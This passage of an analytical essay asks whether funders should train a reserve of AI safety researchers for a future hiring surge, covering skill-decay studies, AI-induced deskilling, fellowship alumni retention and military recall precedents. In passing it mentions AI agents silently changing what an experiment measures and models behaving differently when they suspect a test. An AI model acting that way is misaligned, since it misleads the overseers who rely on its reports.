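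Employers could prepare by identifying in advance the people they would want to hire. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship but would leave out most of the research. Others wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed and independence. Either would save time when a surge came, although the people selected would still need supervisors.

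AI tools could reduce how much supervision each newcomer needs, as the emptier office hours at OpenAI suggest. If a supervisor spends half of their time with each newcomer fixing code and experiments, and AI takes over all of that work, the supervisor can look after four newcomers instead of two.

The interviews suggest the opposite. Senior engineers at the leading AI companies get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. Juniors often accept bad code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. If this doubled the time a supervisor spends checking each newcomer's work, it would cancel the whole gain, and the supervisor could again supervise only two newcomers. Anthropic's finding that intermediate users of its coding agent succeed almost as often as experts suggests that the problem may shrink once people reach basic competence.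 But tools good enough to free supervisors from giving routine help would probably also do much of the routine work that employers now give to juniors.

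## How fast do research skills fade or go out of date?

In the model, a reserve member who had waited two years did 70% as much work as a freshly trained person (*k* = 0.7). That number was invented, and it could be too high, either because people forget their skills or because the skills go out of date. These problems need different remedies. A refresher course can help someone who has forgotten how to design a controlled experiment, but there is no point in relearning a tool that nobody uses any more.

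Psychologists have studied skill decay for over a century, mostly with tasks much simpler than research.

### How much do people lose without practice?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. In the typical study, researchers trained a group, tested it straight away, and tested it again after a gap without practice. Arthur and colleagues were thinking partly of military reservists, who may train only once or twice a year.

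Because the studies used different tests, Arthur and colleagues converted every result into an *effect size*, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). Suppose newly trained people average 70 points on a test, and about two-thirds of them score between 60 and 80. If their average falls to 60 after a gap, the effect size is −1. The average person now does about as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom out of 100 just after training.

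After more than a year without practice, the average effect size was about −1.3 (−1.4 in the abstract). At −1.4, roughly 92% of newly trained people would outscore the average person who had stopped practising. Arthur and colleagues describe this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound much smaller. An effect size doesn't measure what share of someone's earlier performance is left.

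The figure for gaps of over a year comes from only three results. Half of the 178 results left after removing outliers came from gaps of a week or less. The losses also don't grow steadily with time. People tested after one to three months had lost less (−0.65) than people tested within a week (−1.01), probably because different studies used different tasks.

In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) analyzed much more data, with 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources. Tatel and Phillip Ackerman later published a version of the analysis as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). The analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube or flying a drone. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without regular use. Speed fell by 0.06, and so did scores that combined speed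 and accuracy.

Tatel also compared these losses with what people had gained from training. The table shows how much of that gain was left.

| Time without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 months | none | 12% | 16% |

The gain in accuracy disappears sooner than the gain in speed, largely because training had raised accuracy by less. The difference between their monthly rates of loss wasn't statistically significant, so the first column is less worrying than it looks, even though overseers need accuracy more than speed.

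The bottom row is uncertain because only 14 of the 493 gaps in the main analysis were longer than a year. The length of the gap also explained only 5 to 15% of the real differences between results. Two people who have been away for a year may therefore have kept very different amounts of skill, depending on what they learned, how well they learned it and what they did in the meantime.

The averages could be too low or too high. Many researchers reported one score for a whole retest, which hides some of the loss because people were already getting better again during the retest. But people lost accuracy 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world ones. That gap is larger than the average monthly loss, so the averages may exaggerate how quickly people lose skills they learned for a job.

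Some real-world skills fade quickly. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

### Which skills last longest?

Research is mostly mental work, and Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that people lost more on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). Their cognitive tasks ranged from problem solving to memorising nonsense syllables, which few people would expect to remember. When Tatel repeated their analysis using only skills with a physical component, the loss of accuracy within a week fell from about 1 standard deviation to 0.13. Much of the early forgetting in the 1998 analysis therefore probably came from tasks like memorising nonsense syllables.

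The 1998 comparison also left out studies in which people rehearsed a task in their heads during the gap. Mental rehearsal helps more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. A reserve member who reads new papers and looks for flaws in them is doing something similar, and might lose less skill than the figures suggest.

Skills also seem to fade more slowly when the task is complex. Wang pooled studies of workplace training in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* and found only modest decay on complex tasks. Tatel reports that in a later version of that work, the average loss was 0.26 standard deviations for tasks with many distinct steps and 0.50 for tasks with few. One explanation is that people have to put more effort into learning something complicated. But Wang also found more decay on tasks with heavy cognitive demands. AI safety research is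 both complex and cognitively demanding, and the existing studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

The evidence that thorough learning lasts is stronger. *Overlearning* means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. A trainee who needs ten attempts to do a task without error and then does five more has overlearned it by 50%. An earlier meta-analysis, which both Arthur and Tatel cite, found that overlearning moderately improved retention, with an effect size of 0.63. Arthur and colleagues found little effect themselves, but only 30 of their results included any information about overlearning.

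How long people retain skills also depends on what they knew before the course. Arthur and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with earlier training in a subject remembered more in the long run, even though everyone had been equally good when the new training ended. Two fellows could produce equally good projects in the same summer, one after four years of a machine-learning doctorate and the other after a few online courses. If Bahrick's finding carries over, the first would still be useful after two years in another job, and the second might have to start again. A funder who wants the reserve to last should therefore consider fellows' prior knowledge as well as their performance in the fellowship.

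Even a little practice seems to go a long way. In Tatel's analysis, occasional chances to use a skill slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is large next to the average loss of 0.08. These chances included earlier retention tests, so testing people now and then may itself help to keep them in practice. (The effect wasn't statistically significant for speed or for mixed scores.)

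Performance may also drop more when conditions differ from those of the original training. In the 1998 data, the average loss was 0.94 standard deviations when the retest closely matched the training and 2.07 when something had changed, though the second figure comes from only four results. A reserve member would probably return to a new employer, new colleagues and an unfamiliar codebase, so the changed conditions are the more realistic case.

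None of these studies measured the skills a safety researcher needs. Arthur's review predates MATS by more than twenty years, and Tatel excluded purely mental tasks. Their tasks also tend to have a known right answer, whereas good researchers can disagree about whether a problem is worth six months' work. Based on these figures, an idle reserve would probably lose a good deal of its skill within a year or two, but they aren't enough to estimate *k*.

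Fellowship programmes could measure how fast research skills fade fairly cheaply. They could give every fellow a flawed study to criticise at the end of the programme, then give a similar one to a third of the fellows after six months, another third after a year and the rest after two years. Each person should take only one later test because, as Tatel points out, an earlier test counts as practice. The programmes should also record how many days each person then needs to get back to their old standard.

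### Lapsed skills come back faster than people first learned them

How quickly people recover a skill may matter more to a reserve than how much they have forgotten. Tatel describes several early experiments, most with one or two subjects, often the experimenter. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type over five months and tested how fast the skill came back after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these experiments usually couldn't match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Psychologists call the time saved *relearning savings*.

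The model can include these savings. If a lapsed member needs a fraction *r* of the original training time to recover, they are useful for the remaining 1 − *r* of the reserve's head start, *L*. So, ignoring whatever they get done while relearning,

*k* = 1 − *r*

If Swift's 11 days had fully restored his typing, *r* would be 11 ÷ 50, or 0.22, and *k* would be 0.78. In the invented example with 748 people absorbed, each researcher-year would cost about $286,000, slightly less than the original $318,000. If people never recovered their skills and *k* were the 16% of mixed-score gains left after two years, each would cost about $1.4 million. So with the same amount of forgetting, a reserve can be good or terrible value depending on how fast people relearn.

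An employer doesn't have to pay for a refresher until the surge comes. If it cost $5,000 a person, an invented figure, retraining all 748 would cost about $3.7 million in a surge, or $1.1 million in expectation, which is small next to the $50 million already spent on training. But the refresher would need instructors just when experienced people were busiest. Someone relearning how to judge experiments needs a person to tell them when they are wrong, whereas Swift could practise typing by himself.

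Being able to relearn a skill faster than the first time hardly helps in an emergency that lasts only days, because someone who needs three weeks to get back to normal will miss it. A reserve for such emergencies needs people who are already in practice, whereas a reserve for a two-year crunch can include people who need a few weeks to get back up to speed.

### Some skills lose their value while people still have them

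A research skill can become obsolete even if the researcher keeps practising it. In 2024, AI models still failed most of CORE-Bench's reproduction tasks, but by Anthropic's account they had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, so its scores no longer separated the best models. A fellow who had learned in 2024 to get other people's research code running, and had practised every day since, would still have the skill, but employers could increasingly use AI for that work.

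In Tatel's data, the average gain in accuracy also disappears after about fifteen months. The matching timing is a coincidence, but it shows that over the time a reserve would wait, skills going out of date can matter as much as skills fading. Which matters more depends on the kind of work.

Coding skills are at greater risk of going out of date than of fading. Most technical fellows have programmed for years before they arrive, so they should recover the skill quickly after a break. But AI systems now write much of the code, and knowing the commands of a particular software library is worth less than it was. Reading code critically should keep its value for longer, because someone still has to notice when an AI agent has changed what an experiment measures without reporting it.

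Skills in experimental method, by contrast, go out of date slowly. The reasons for having a control group, or for keeping test questions away from the system being trained, don't change when a new model comes out. It will also make sense for a long time to ask whether a winning method was just the luckiest of 150 attempts. Fading is the bigger problem, since many fellows have practised these skills on only one or two research projects of their own.

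Knowledge of current models goes out of date fastest, such as which models behave differently when they suspect a test, which safeguards people have learned to get round, and what an agent can do unsupervised. Someone who remembered exactly how a 2024 model behaved could still be badly wrong about a 2026 one. People who use the latest models at work pick up much of this knowledge. Others would have to catch up at the start of a surge, and some of what they needed to know might be unpublished.

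Research judgement, meaning the ability to choose a good problem and tell whether a result supports its conclusion, probably goes out of date more slowly than anything else on the list. So decay is the greater threat, although the studies of typing and breathing tubes are almost no help in estimating how fast that happens. A more serious problem may be that most fellows finish with little judgement. A few months is a short time to learn it, and people who spend the next two years outside research miss the feedback that would have taught them the rest.

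Obsolescence also makes relearning savings smaller, because nobody can relearn what they never knew. Let *f* be the share of a member's training that new methods have replaced, and suppose that learning the replacements takes as long as the original material did. Then

*k* = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)

If half of the training is out of date and *r* is still 0.22, *k* falls to 0.39 and a researcher-year costs about $571,000. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because people who understood the old methods should learn the new ones faster than beginners would. It also assumes that members don't follow the field while they wait. It matters what a fellowship teaches, because if only a tenth of the material goes out of date, *k* is about 0.7, the value in the original example.

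Training that has to last for years should therefore focus on experimental method and practice in judging results, as Ord's argument about lasting improvements would suggest. Fellowships have a reason to teach this year's tools instead, because fellows want jobs now and employers want people who know those tools.

### Does working with AI weaken the ability to check it?

Members of a working reserve should avoid most of the decay because they use their skills every day. But many will use AI tools at work, and if they rely on those tools to notice problems, they may get worse at noticing problems themselves, which is an overseer's main job.

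The best-known evidence comes from doctors who look for precancerous growths, called adenomas, during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022 at four Polish centres that started using AI to detect growths in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, more than 1,400 in total.

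Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop. In about 60 of every 1,000 patients, doctors would miss adenomas they would previously have found, though the number could plausibly be as low as 16 or as high as 105.

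The fall of about a fifth within a few months doesn't look like ordinary decay through lack of use, because these doctors were still doing colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. Doctors used to a machine that highlights suspicious spots may look less carefully when it's off. If so, a few weeks without the tool might bring the old habits back, but the study didn't test this.

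The study also compared two periods instead of running an experiment on deskilling, so other things may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients. People aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a somewhat younger group would lower the detection rate even if every doctor worked as before. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI. A difference in age therefore doesn't explain the drop, but other changes might. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about blaming AI alone.

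Other evidence points the opposite way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues of the same kind of detection tool and calls it "a reassuring signal". A tool that repeatedly flags growths a doctor has missed could plausibly teach the doctor what to look for. Whether people learn from a tool or rely on it may depend on whether they judge for themselves before seeing its answer.

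Overseeing AI is very different from performing a colonoscopy, because a doctor has a good idea of what to look for, while an overseer may not know what sort of mistake to expect. Overseers' unaided performance still matters even though they will normally have AI tools, because they are most needed where those tools can't be trusted. If an agent and the AI reviewer checking its work both miss the same error, only a person who still habitually checks the work themselves is likely to notice it.

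The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before the AI arrived. But someone who enters AI safety now may have used AI for every experiment they have run, and may never have learned to spot a bad one without help. The juniors described in the MATS interviews, who build on bad AI-written code, may already be in this position. Such people would have no old skill to relearn, so *r* would be close to 1 for that part of the job.

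An employer hiring from a working reserve could test for this. A candidate might spend half a day looking for planted errors in an AI-written study without AI help, then do the same on a second study with the usual AI tools. Someone who did well only with the tools might still be a productive researcher, but would be a poor choice for work where the tools themselves may not be trustworthy.

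## Do trained people stay in the field, and would those who left come back?

A reserve member who has kept every skill still can't help in a surge if employers can't find them or they turn the job down. The model represents this with the staying rate, *s*, and the share of leavers who would return, *q*. The values used so far, 80% a year for *s* and 30% for *q*, were invented. Training programmes publish a lot about their alumni, but mostly about those who found work.

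### What programmes report about their alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

The 1.4% is one person, and two more chose the same category but answered too late to be counted. MATS lists how all three described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a language model. Another worked on both alignment and pretraining there. The third was at a start-up incubator and described the work as "AI safety-boosting startups", which doesn't sound much like capabilities work.

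The survey's category of current work was also broad. The descriptions MATS quotes include the first year of a graduate degree and a project at AI Safety Camp, another training programme. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

MATS more recently reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, close to the survey's combined 78% for employed and independent researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats 80% as a rough ceiling for late-stage fellowships, those that could lead straight into a job. It says the share may be lower, especially for programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people who care less about the cause.

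The widest comparison is Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships. It also suggests that around 80% work in AI safety. That figure is only a rough guide, because Clay produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. The counts of repeat fellowships are firmer, and show that about 11% of participants did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% at MATS, 20% at ERA, a programme in Cambridge, and zero at two of the smallest programmes. People who go from one fellowship to the next are still in the field but have not yet been hired.

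BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* follows 342 people from an earlier stage, when BlueDot offered them places on a course that cost it about £440 a student. Only 18 of them were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later checked everyone's online profiles, sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 (36%) were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. Of the 105 extra people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted a career in the field.

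Some programmes report higher retention but explain their figures less. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes, LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship's figure, 58 of 83 alumni, appears only in an appeal for donations. Only two of the 17 programmes publish the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

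### Why none of this gives an annual staying rate

To measure *s*, someone has to follow a group of people in the reserve and count how many are still in it a year later. Most of these figures instead show how many alumni were in the field on one date. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work on AI safety this year and 80 do next year. They could be the same 80 people, or 15 could have left while 15 others found jobs, in which case only 65 of the original 80 (81%) stayed. Clay notes that someone could use the same data to find what share of people still work in AI safety one, two or three years after a fellowship.

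The length of the period matters too. If 80% of a group were still there after two years, and the same share stayed each year, the annual rate would be 89%. Using the 80% figure as *s* could therefore be too pessimistic for people with jobs and still too optimistic for people without them.

BlueDot's 36% measures entry into the field. Nearly everyone on the course started outside it, and about a third of them got in within roughly two years. The figure doesn't show whether the original 18 stayed in the field. It also probably understates the rate of entry among people who took the course seriously, because it includes everyone who was offered a place, and in 2022 BlueDot had no reliable record of who turned up.

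Non-response could greatly distort the MATS survey. The 72 people who answered were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 didn't. Among respondents, 78% worked on AI safety, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Counting only people with jobs or internships, and not those working independently, the range is 22% to 76%.

The truth is unlikely to be at either end, but people with good news are probably more willing to answer a survey. MATS received 123 responses to another survey in 2025, and according to an analysis of them, the respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Probably a little over a quarter of alumni replied, since the programme had 446 according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd from around the start of 2026.

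Independent researchers made up 29% of the 2024 respondents, or about 21 people. A programme measuring whether its alumni do safety research can reasonably count them as successes, but for the surge-reserve argument they look more like the reserve itself. They are trained and doing research, and no organisation employs them. Some have a grant or their own research agenda and may not want a job, but others are presumably independent because nobody offered them one.

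Doing independent research or looking for a safety job doesn't sound like something many people could keep up for years. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety jobs for years, had found short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that any of it would do much good. If people like these give up after eighteen months, a survey taken at twelve months will count them as having stayed.

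MATS also selects people who are unusually likely to persist. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. The audit suggests that people this keen would often have gone into alignment research anyway, so the share of MATS alumni who stay in the field may partly reflect whom it selects. Filling a thousand extra funded places would require accepting lower-ranked applicants, who might be less willing to wait for demand to rise.

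### Nobody seems to have followed the people who weren't hired

The people who matter most for a reserve are those who finished their training, wanted a safety job and didn't get one. There are no good figures on what they do next. A study of rejected fellowship applicants, who often have similar backgrounds but missed the training, would be the closest substitute. The audit found that none of the 17 programmes had published one.

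*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. At least three of the 18 had left secure, well-paid jobs to try. Many had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager said each round usually produced at least 20 people who looked qualified to go straight to the next stage.

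So at least some capable people keep trying for a long time. But the interviews can't show how common that is, because most of the 18 interviewees volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject. People who had given up and returned to other work would have had little reason to volunteer. The interviewees were also mid-career professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, and may have had more savings and better jobs to fall back on than recent graduates have.

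Employers give most of these people little idea why they were turned down. Seven interviewees raised this, and candidates often couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had applied at a bad time. This matters for a reserve because candidates who hear nothing will probably conclude that the field doesn't want them, whereas they would have a reason to stay in touch and try again if they knew they were good enough but there was no room. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends that programmes tell applicants when they met the standard and lost out only for lack of places. That would cost almost nothing and might raise *s* more than another month of training would.

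A reserve could well contain people employers would have been glad to hire had they known more about them, because early impressions of a researcher's promise can be wrong. In the audit, a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers and compared early impressions of their promise with later ones. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the ratings moved by more than that. One of the two researchers who eventually did best was first rated "below average". A reserve would also contain people who were rightly turned down, and employers would have to tell the two groups apart quickly.

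Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the audit's proposed method for measuring what fellowships achieve. Programmes score their applicants and accept those above some cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able, so if the accepted group is much more likely to be doing safety work eighteen months later, the fellowship probably made the difference. Researchers could find most outcomes on public profiles, without a survey. Each cohort is small, so several programmes would need to combine their data.

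That comparison would show whether training brings people into the field. To estimate *s*, programmes would also need to record which graduates wanted a safety job but didn't have one, and check on them every six months.

In its reply to the audit, MATS objected to admitting people at random, arguing that only a few years may remain before artificial general intelligence and that every cohort counts. But looking up past applicants wouldn't change who gets in.

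### How many end up making AI more capable?

Critics of training programmes have long worried that some graduates will go on to build more powerful AI. A surplus of graduates makes this more likely, because people with a fellowship on their CV but no safety job still need an income, and AI companies are hiring.

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd answered that most of these people would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. MATS also tried to discourage people who mainly wanted an industry career by paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants to engage with difficult questions about AI safety. Kidd estimated that adding one typical MATS participant to safety research was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. Kidd reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation,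 while safety research still had plenty of easy gains left.

A later commenter, apparently from MATS because they refer to "our alumni", says that long-term career data show alumni in safety and capabilities jobs at a ratio of 8 to 1. That is much lower than in the 2024 survey, where employed safety researchers outnumbered capabilities researchers by about 35 to 1. Some people may have changed jobs since, or those who went into capabilities may have been less likely to answer a survey from a safety programme. The two counts may also define safety and capabilities work differently, as the incubator example suggests they could.

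Clay's data suggest something in between. About 30 of the 647 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. Some of them may do security or policy work, so the share in capabilities is probably lower. But the figure leaves out anyone building powerful models at a smaller company.

People also disagree about how many trainees could go into capabilities research, relative to safety, before that cancelled the benefit. According to one defence of MATS, even an equal split would be fine. In its made-up example, the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But that helps only if the ratio is what counts. The extra capabilities researchers would also bring dangerous systems closer, leaving safety researchers less time to finish their work.

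It seems more useful to ask how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher makes up for. Kidd estimated 5 to 10 in 2023. The comment with the 8 to 1 ratio puts the number nearer 100 but says 10 isn't crazy. With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, training would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers could undo. Anyone who accepts even the lowest of these estimates can ignore the drift into capabilities work.

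The strongest critics don't accept that all eight count as working on safety. Some research called safety makes today's models more reliable and easier to sell, which helps companies build the next ones. If the same methods then fail on much more powerful systems, the research may have brought the danger closer without making anyone safer. On that view, an alumnus with "alignment" in their job title might need to be counted as a capabilities researcher.

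Averages can also hide a few people who have very large effects. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, at least loosely, out of early efforts to get people to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. One critic argues that if those companies count as results of field-building, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. Defenders reply that the same efforts must then also get credit for the whole AI risk movement, without which the world would be facing the technology with less understanding of its risks. They also argue that so much money now goes into AI that a few more recruits will speed it up far less than the founders did. That is probably right about an ordinary fellowship graduate, but it is less reassuring about a programme that aims to produce founders.

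A reserve looks worse than MATS on this measure because its members aren't doing safety jobs that could make up for those who move into capabilities work. In the invented example, 360 of the 1,000 trainees leave within two years. Suppose a tenth of them, 36 people, go into capabilities work they wouldn't otherwise have done. If people leave evenly through each year, those 36 will have done about 38 person-years of capabilities work by the time the surge arrives. If they all continue for another five years, the total will be about 218.

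The reserve's expected gain was 157 researcher-years of safety work. If one year of safety work makes up for 5 to 10 years of capabilities work, drift into capabilities work cancels 22 to 44 of those 157 years, which still leaves a net gain. The reserve would be harmful overall if a year of capabilities work did more than about 72% as much harm as a year of safety work did good.

The gain also depends on a surge that has only a 30% chance of coming, while the drift into capabilities work happens either way. Someone who thinks a surge is very unlikely should therefore worry more about where the trainees go, even if they think each capabilities researcher does little damage.

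### When is a job elsewhere a loss?

Kidd is right to count some alumni who return to industry or academia as successes, but a job that keeps someone skilled doesn't necessarily leave them free to come back to safety work. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two can differ. *Return* is the chance that the person would take a safety job in a surge, and *k* is how much work they would do compared with a newly trained person.

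| Job while waiting | Return | *k* | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate on a related subject | 60% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Machine-learning engineer at an ordinary company | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Building models at a leading AI company | 15% | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Selling houses | 40% | 0.35 | 0.14 |

With these numbers, someone at a leading AI company adds no more to the reserve than someone selling houses. The AI company employee has the best skills on the list but also the most to give up by leaving, possibly including a large salary and shares. After two years among colleagues who think the work is a good idea, they may think so too. Their employer would also be busiest in the kind of crisis that would make outsiders want to hire them.

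But that person could be very useful without changing employers, as Anthropic's product engineers were when the company moved them to security work in April 2026. If the crunch is mainly inside a few companies, a trained person who has drifted into building models there could start on safety work in days, and the company wouldn't have to vet them. The 15% figure would then be far too low. Whether they moved would depend on the company, not the individual, though, and a company under pressure from competitors might leave them where they were.

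Doctoral students have fewer of these difficulties. A student can usually pause a degree more easily than an engineer with a mortgage and a notice period can leave a job. One respondent to the 2024 survey was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic's alignment researchers that June, and another had taken an idea from MATS back to Imperial College to build a thesis on it.

Whether someone would return depends on their values as well as their circumstances. An engineer who reads new safety papers, knows a few people in the field and still thinks the problem urgent may return for half the pay. Another with the same job and training may have lost interest within a month. Their job titles on LinkedIn would look the same, so even a careful study of public profiles wouldn't give much idea of *q*.

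### What happens when an army calls people back?

Armies have far more experience with calling trained people back than anyone in AI safety. American soldiers typically sign up for eight years, serve four of them, and spend the rest in the Individual Ready Reserve. They have ordinary jobs and don't belong to any unit, but the Army can order them back. This is probably the military reserve most like an idle reserve of fellowship graduates.

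StrategyPage's *Paramilitary* (2004), a short commentary, reports that the Army had recently called up 5,600 of these people and expected about 80% to appear. That would be about 4,480. StrategyPage thought this not bad, given that the Army had kept no real track of them beyond the home address they gave on leaving. It is a forecast and not a count of who came. (StrategyPage also claims that the reserve had never really been used before, which overlooks 1991.)

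The invented example assumes that employers could draw on 748 of 1,000 trainees after two years, or about 75%. That is nearly the 80% that the US Army forecast for people it could order to report. AI safety employers can only ask, so the true figure for a voluntary reserve could easily be lower.

The larger call-up came during the Gulf War. On 18 January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an order that let the government activate up to a million National Guard members and reservists for two years. The Army then authorised the activation of 20,277 people from the Individual Ready Reserve, though fewer may have served, since this was the maximum it could call. The fighting ended on 28 February, less than six weeks after the order. If it took a month to find, process and retrain a recalled soldier, that soldier was ready about a week and a half before the fighting ended.

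GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990), a report by the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Army gave most of these reservists no mobilisation training in the financial years 1987 and 1988. In 1988 the Army spent almost $18 million of the $72 million budgeted for that training on other things. Much of the rest didn't go to the soldiers the Army would need in the first month of a war. GAO explains that the Army gave priority to courses people needed for promotion.

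A safety funder could easily do the same. In a year without a surge, refresher courses for people who may never be called look like the easiest thing in the budget to cut. Any money left would tend to go to courses that help members get their next job, because members would ask for those.

According to GAO, the Army projected that almost 70% of the people it would need from this reserve early in a conflict would be at the lowest enlisted skill levels. It could use that many juniors because its units already had officers and sergeants to lead them. AI safety is short of supervisors instead, so even if everyone who was called back returned, most of the juniors would have no one to supervise them.

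After the 1991 recall, the US Army Research Institute studied the people who came back. Steinberg's *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up* (1991) covered soldiers' attitudes, motivation and concerns. Evans observed one training company of 241 light infantrymen from the day they were processed back into the army. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, by Wisher, Kern and colleagues, examined lost skills and how people regained them, and other researchers collected gunnery results for infantrymen on the Bradley fighting vehicle. An AI safety fellowship programme could run a small version of these studies before any emergency by offering fifty former fellows two weeks' paid work at a month's notice, counting how many accepted, and testing those who came on the first day and the last.

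### Volunteers can say no

Fellowship graduates may have more in common with retired doctors than with soldiers. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread in Britain, the General Medical Council gave temporary registration to thousands of doctors who had recently given up their licences. They didn't have to apply and could opt out.

That was fast, and it removed the legal obstacle to working in the National Health Service. But doctors could be back on the register without having agreed to work. Hospitals still needed to find out who was willing, match them to vacancies and complete the usual checks. Retired doctors also had an unusually good reason to hesitate, since the virus was most dangerous to older people. The number of temporary registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many extra doctors reached a ward.

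The medical register did put nearly everyone who might be able to help on a single list, and everyone on it had once met an agreed standard. In AI safety, each programme has its own list of alumni, and there is no agreed standard or licence to restore. An employer who wanted to know whether a 2024 fellow could still design an evaluation would have to test them.

The losses add up even when none of them is large. As an invented example, suppose employers can contact 90% of 1,000 trained people, 60% of those want the job, 70% of those who want it can start soon enough, and 80% of those pass a basic skills test. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 gives about 0.30, so only about 302 people are available and able to do the work.

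In the model, that would raise the cost per expected researcher-year from $318,000 to about $788,000, even if everyone who passed the test worked as well as before. To fill 200 places, a funder would need to train about 662 people instead of 267, which would cost $33 million instead of $13 million.

Former fellows might be more willing to return during a visible crisis. Many already care about AI safety for its own sake, and a crisis would probably make them care more. The 30% of respondents who would have joined MATS without pay might well leave an ordinary job for a badly paid one if they thought the next two years would be decisive. If new donors funded the surge, the pay might not be bad.

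But the people who would drop everything for safety work are also the most likely to be doing it already, paid or unpaid. Those who have settled into another career have shown that, at least for now, they prefer it to waiting for a safety job. So it seems unwise to assume that a reserve of unhired graduates would respond as well as MATS alumni, and a funder who has never tried calling them back should plan for well under 75% of them to return.

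## What forms could a reserve take, and what could replace it?

How many people come back depends partly on what they do while they wait, which funders can influence. Funders could train people and then offer no further support, which produces an idle reserve. They could steer graduates into related jobs or keep a register of vetted people. They could also pay safety organisations to employ more staff than they need today. The starting times in the table are rough guesses.

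| Design | Who pays during the wait | What keeps skills fresh | How soon people could start | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle reserve of fellowship graduates | The graduates | Very little | Weeks to months, with hiring and relearning | People settle into other careers |
| Working reserve in related jobs | Employers outside the field | Daily work | One to three months, because of notice periods | Members or their employers refuse when the call comes |
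| Vetted register with refreshers | A government or safety funder | Exercises and short courses | Days to weeks | The list goes stale, or several employers count on the same people |
| Larger safety organisations | Safety funders | Safety work itself | At once | The money or the supervisors run out |

### What do a place and a job cost?

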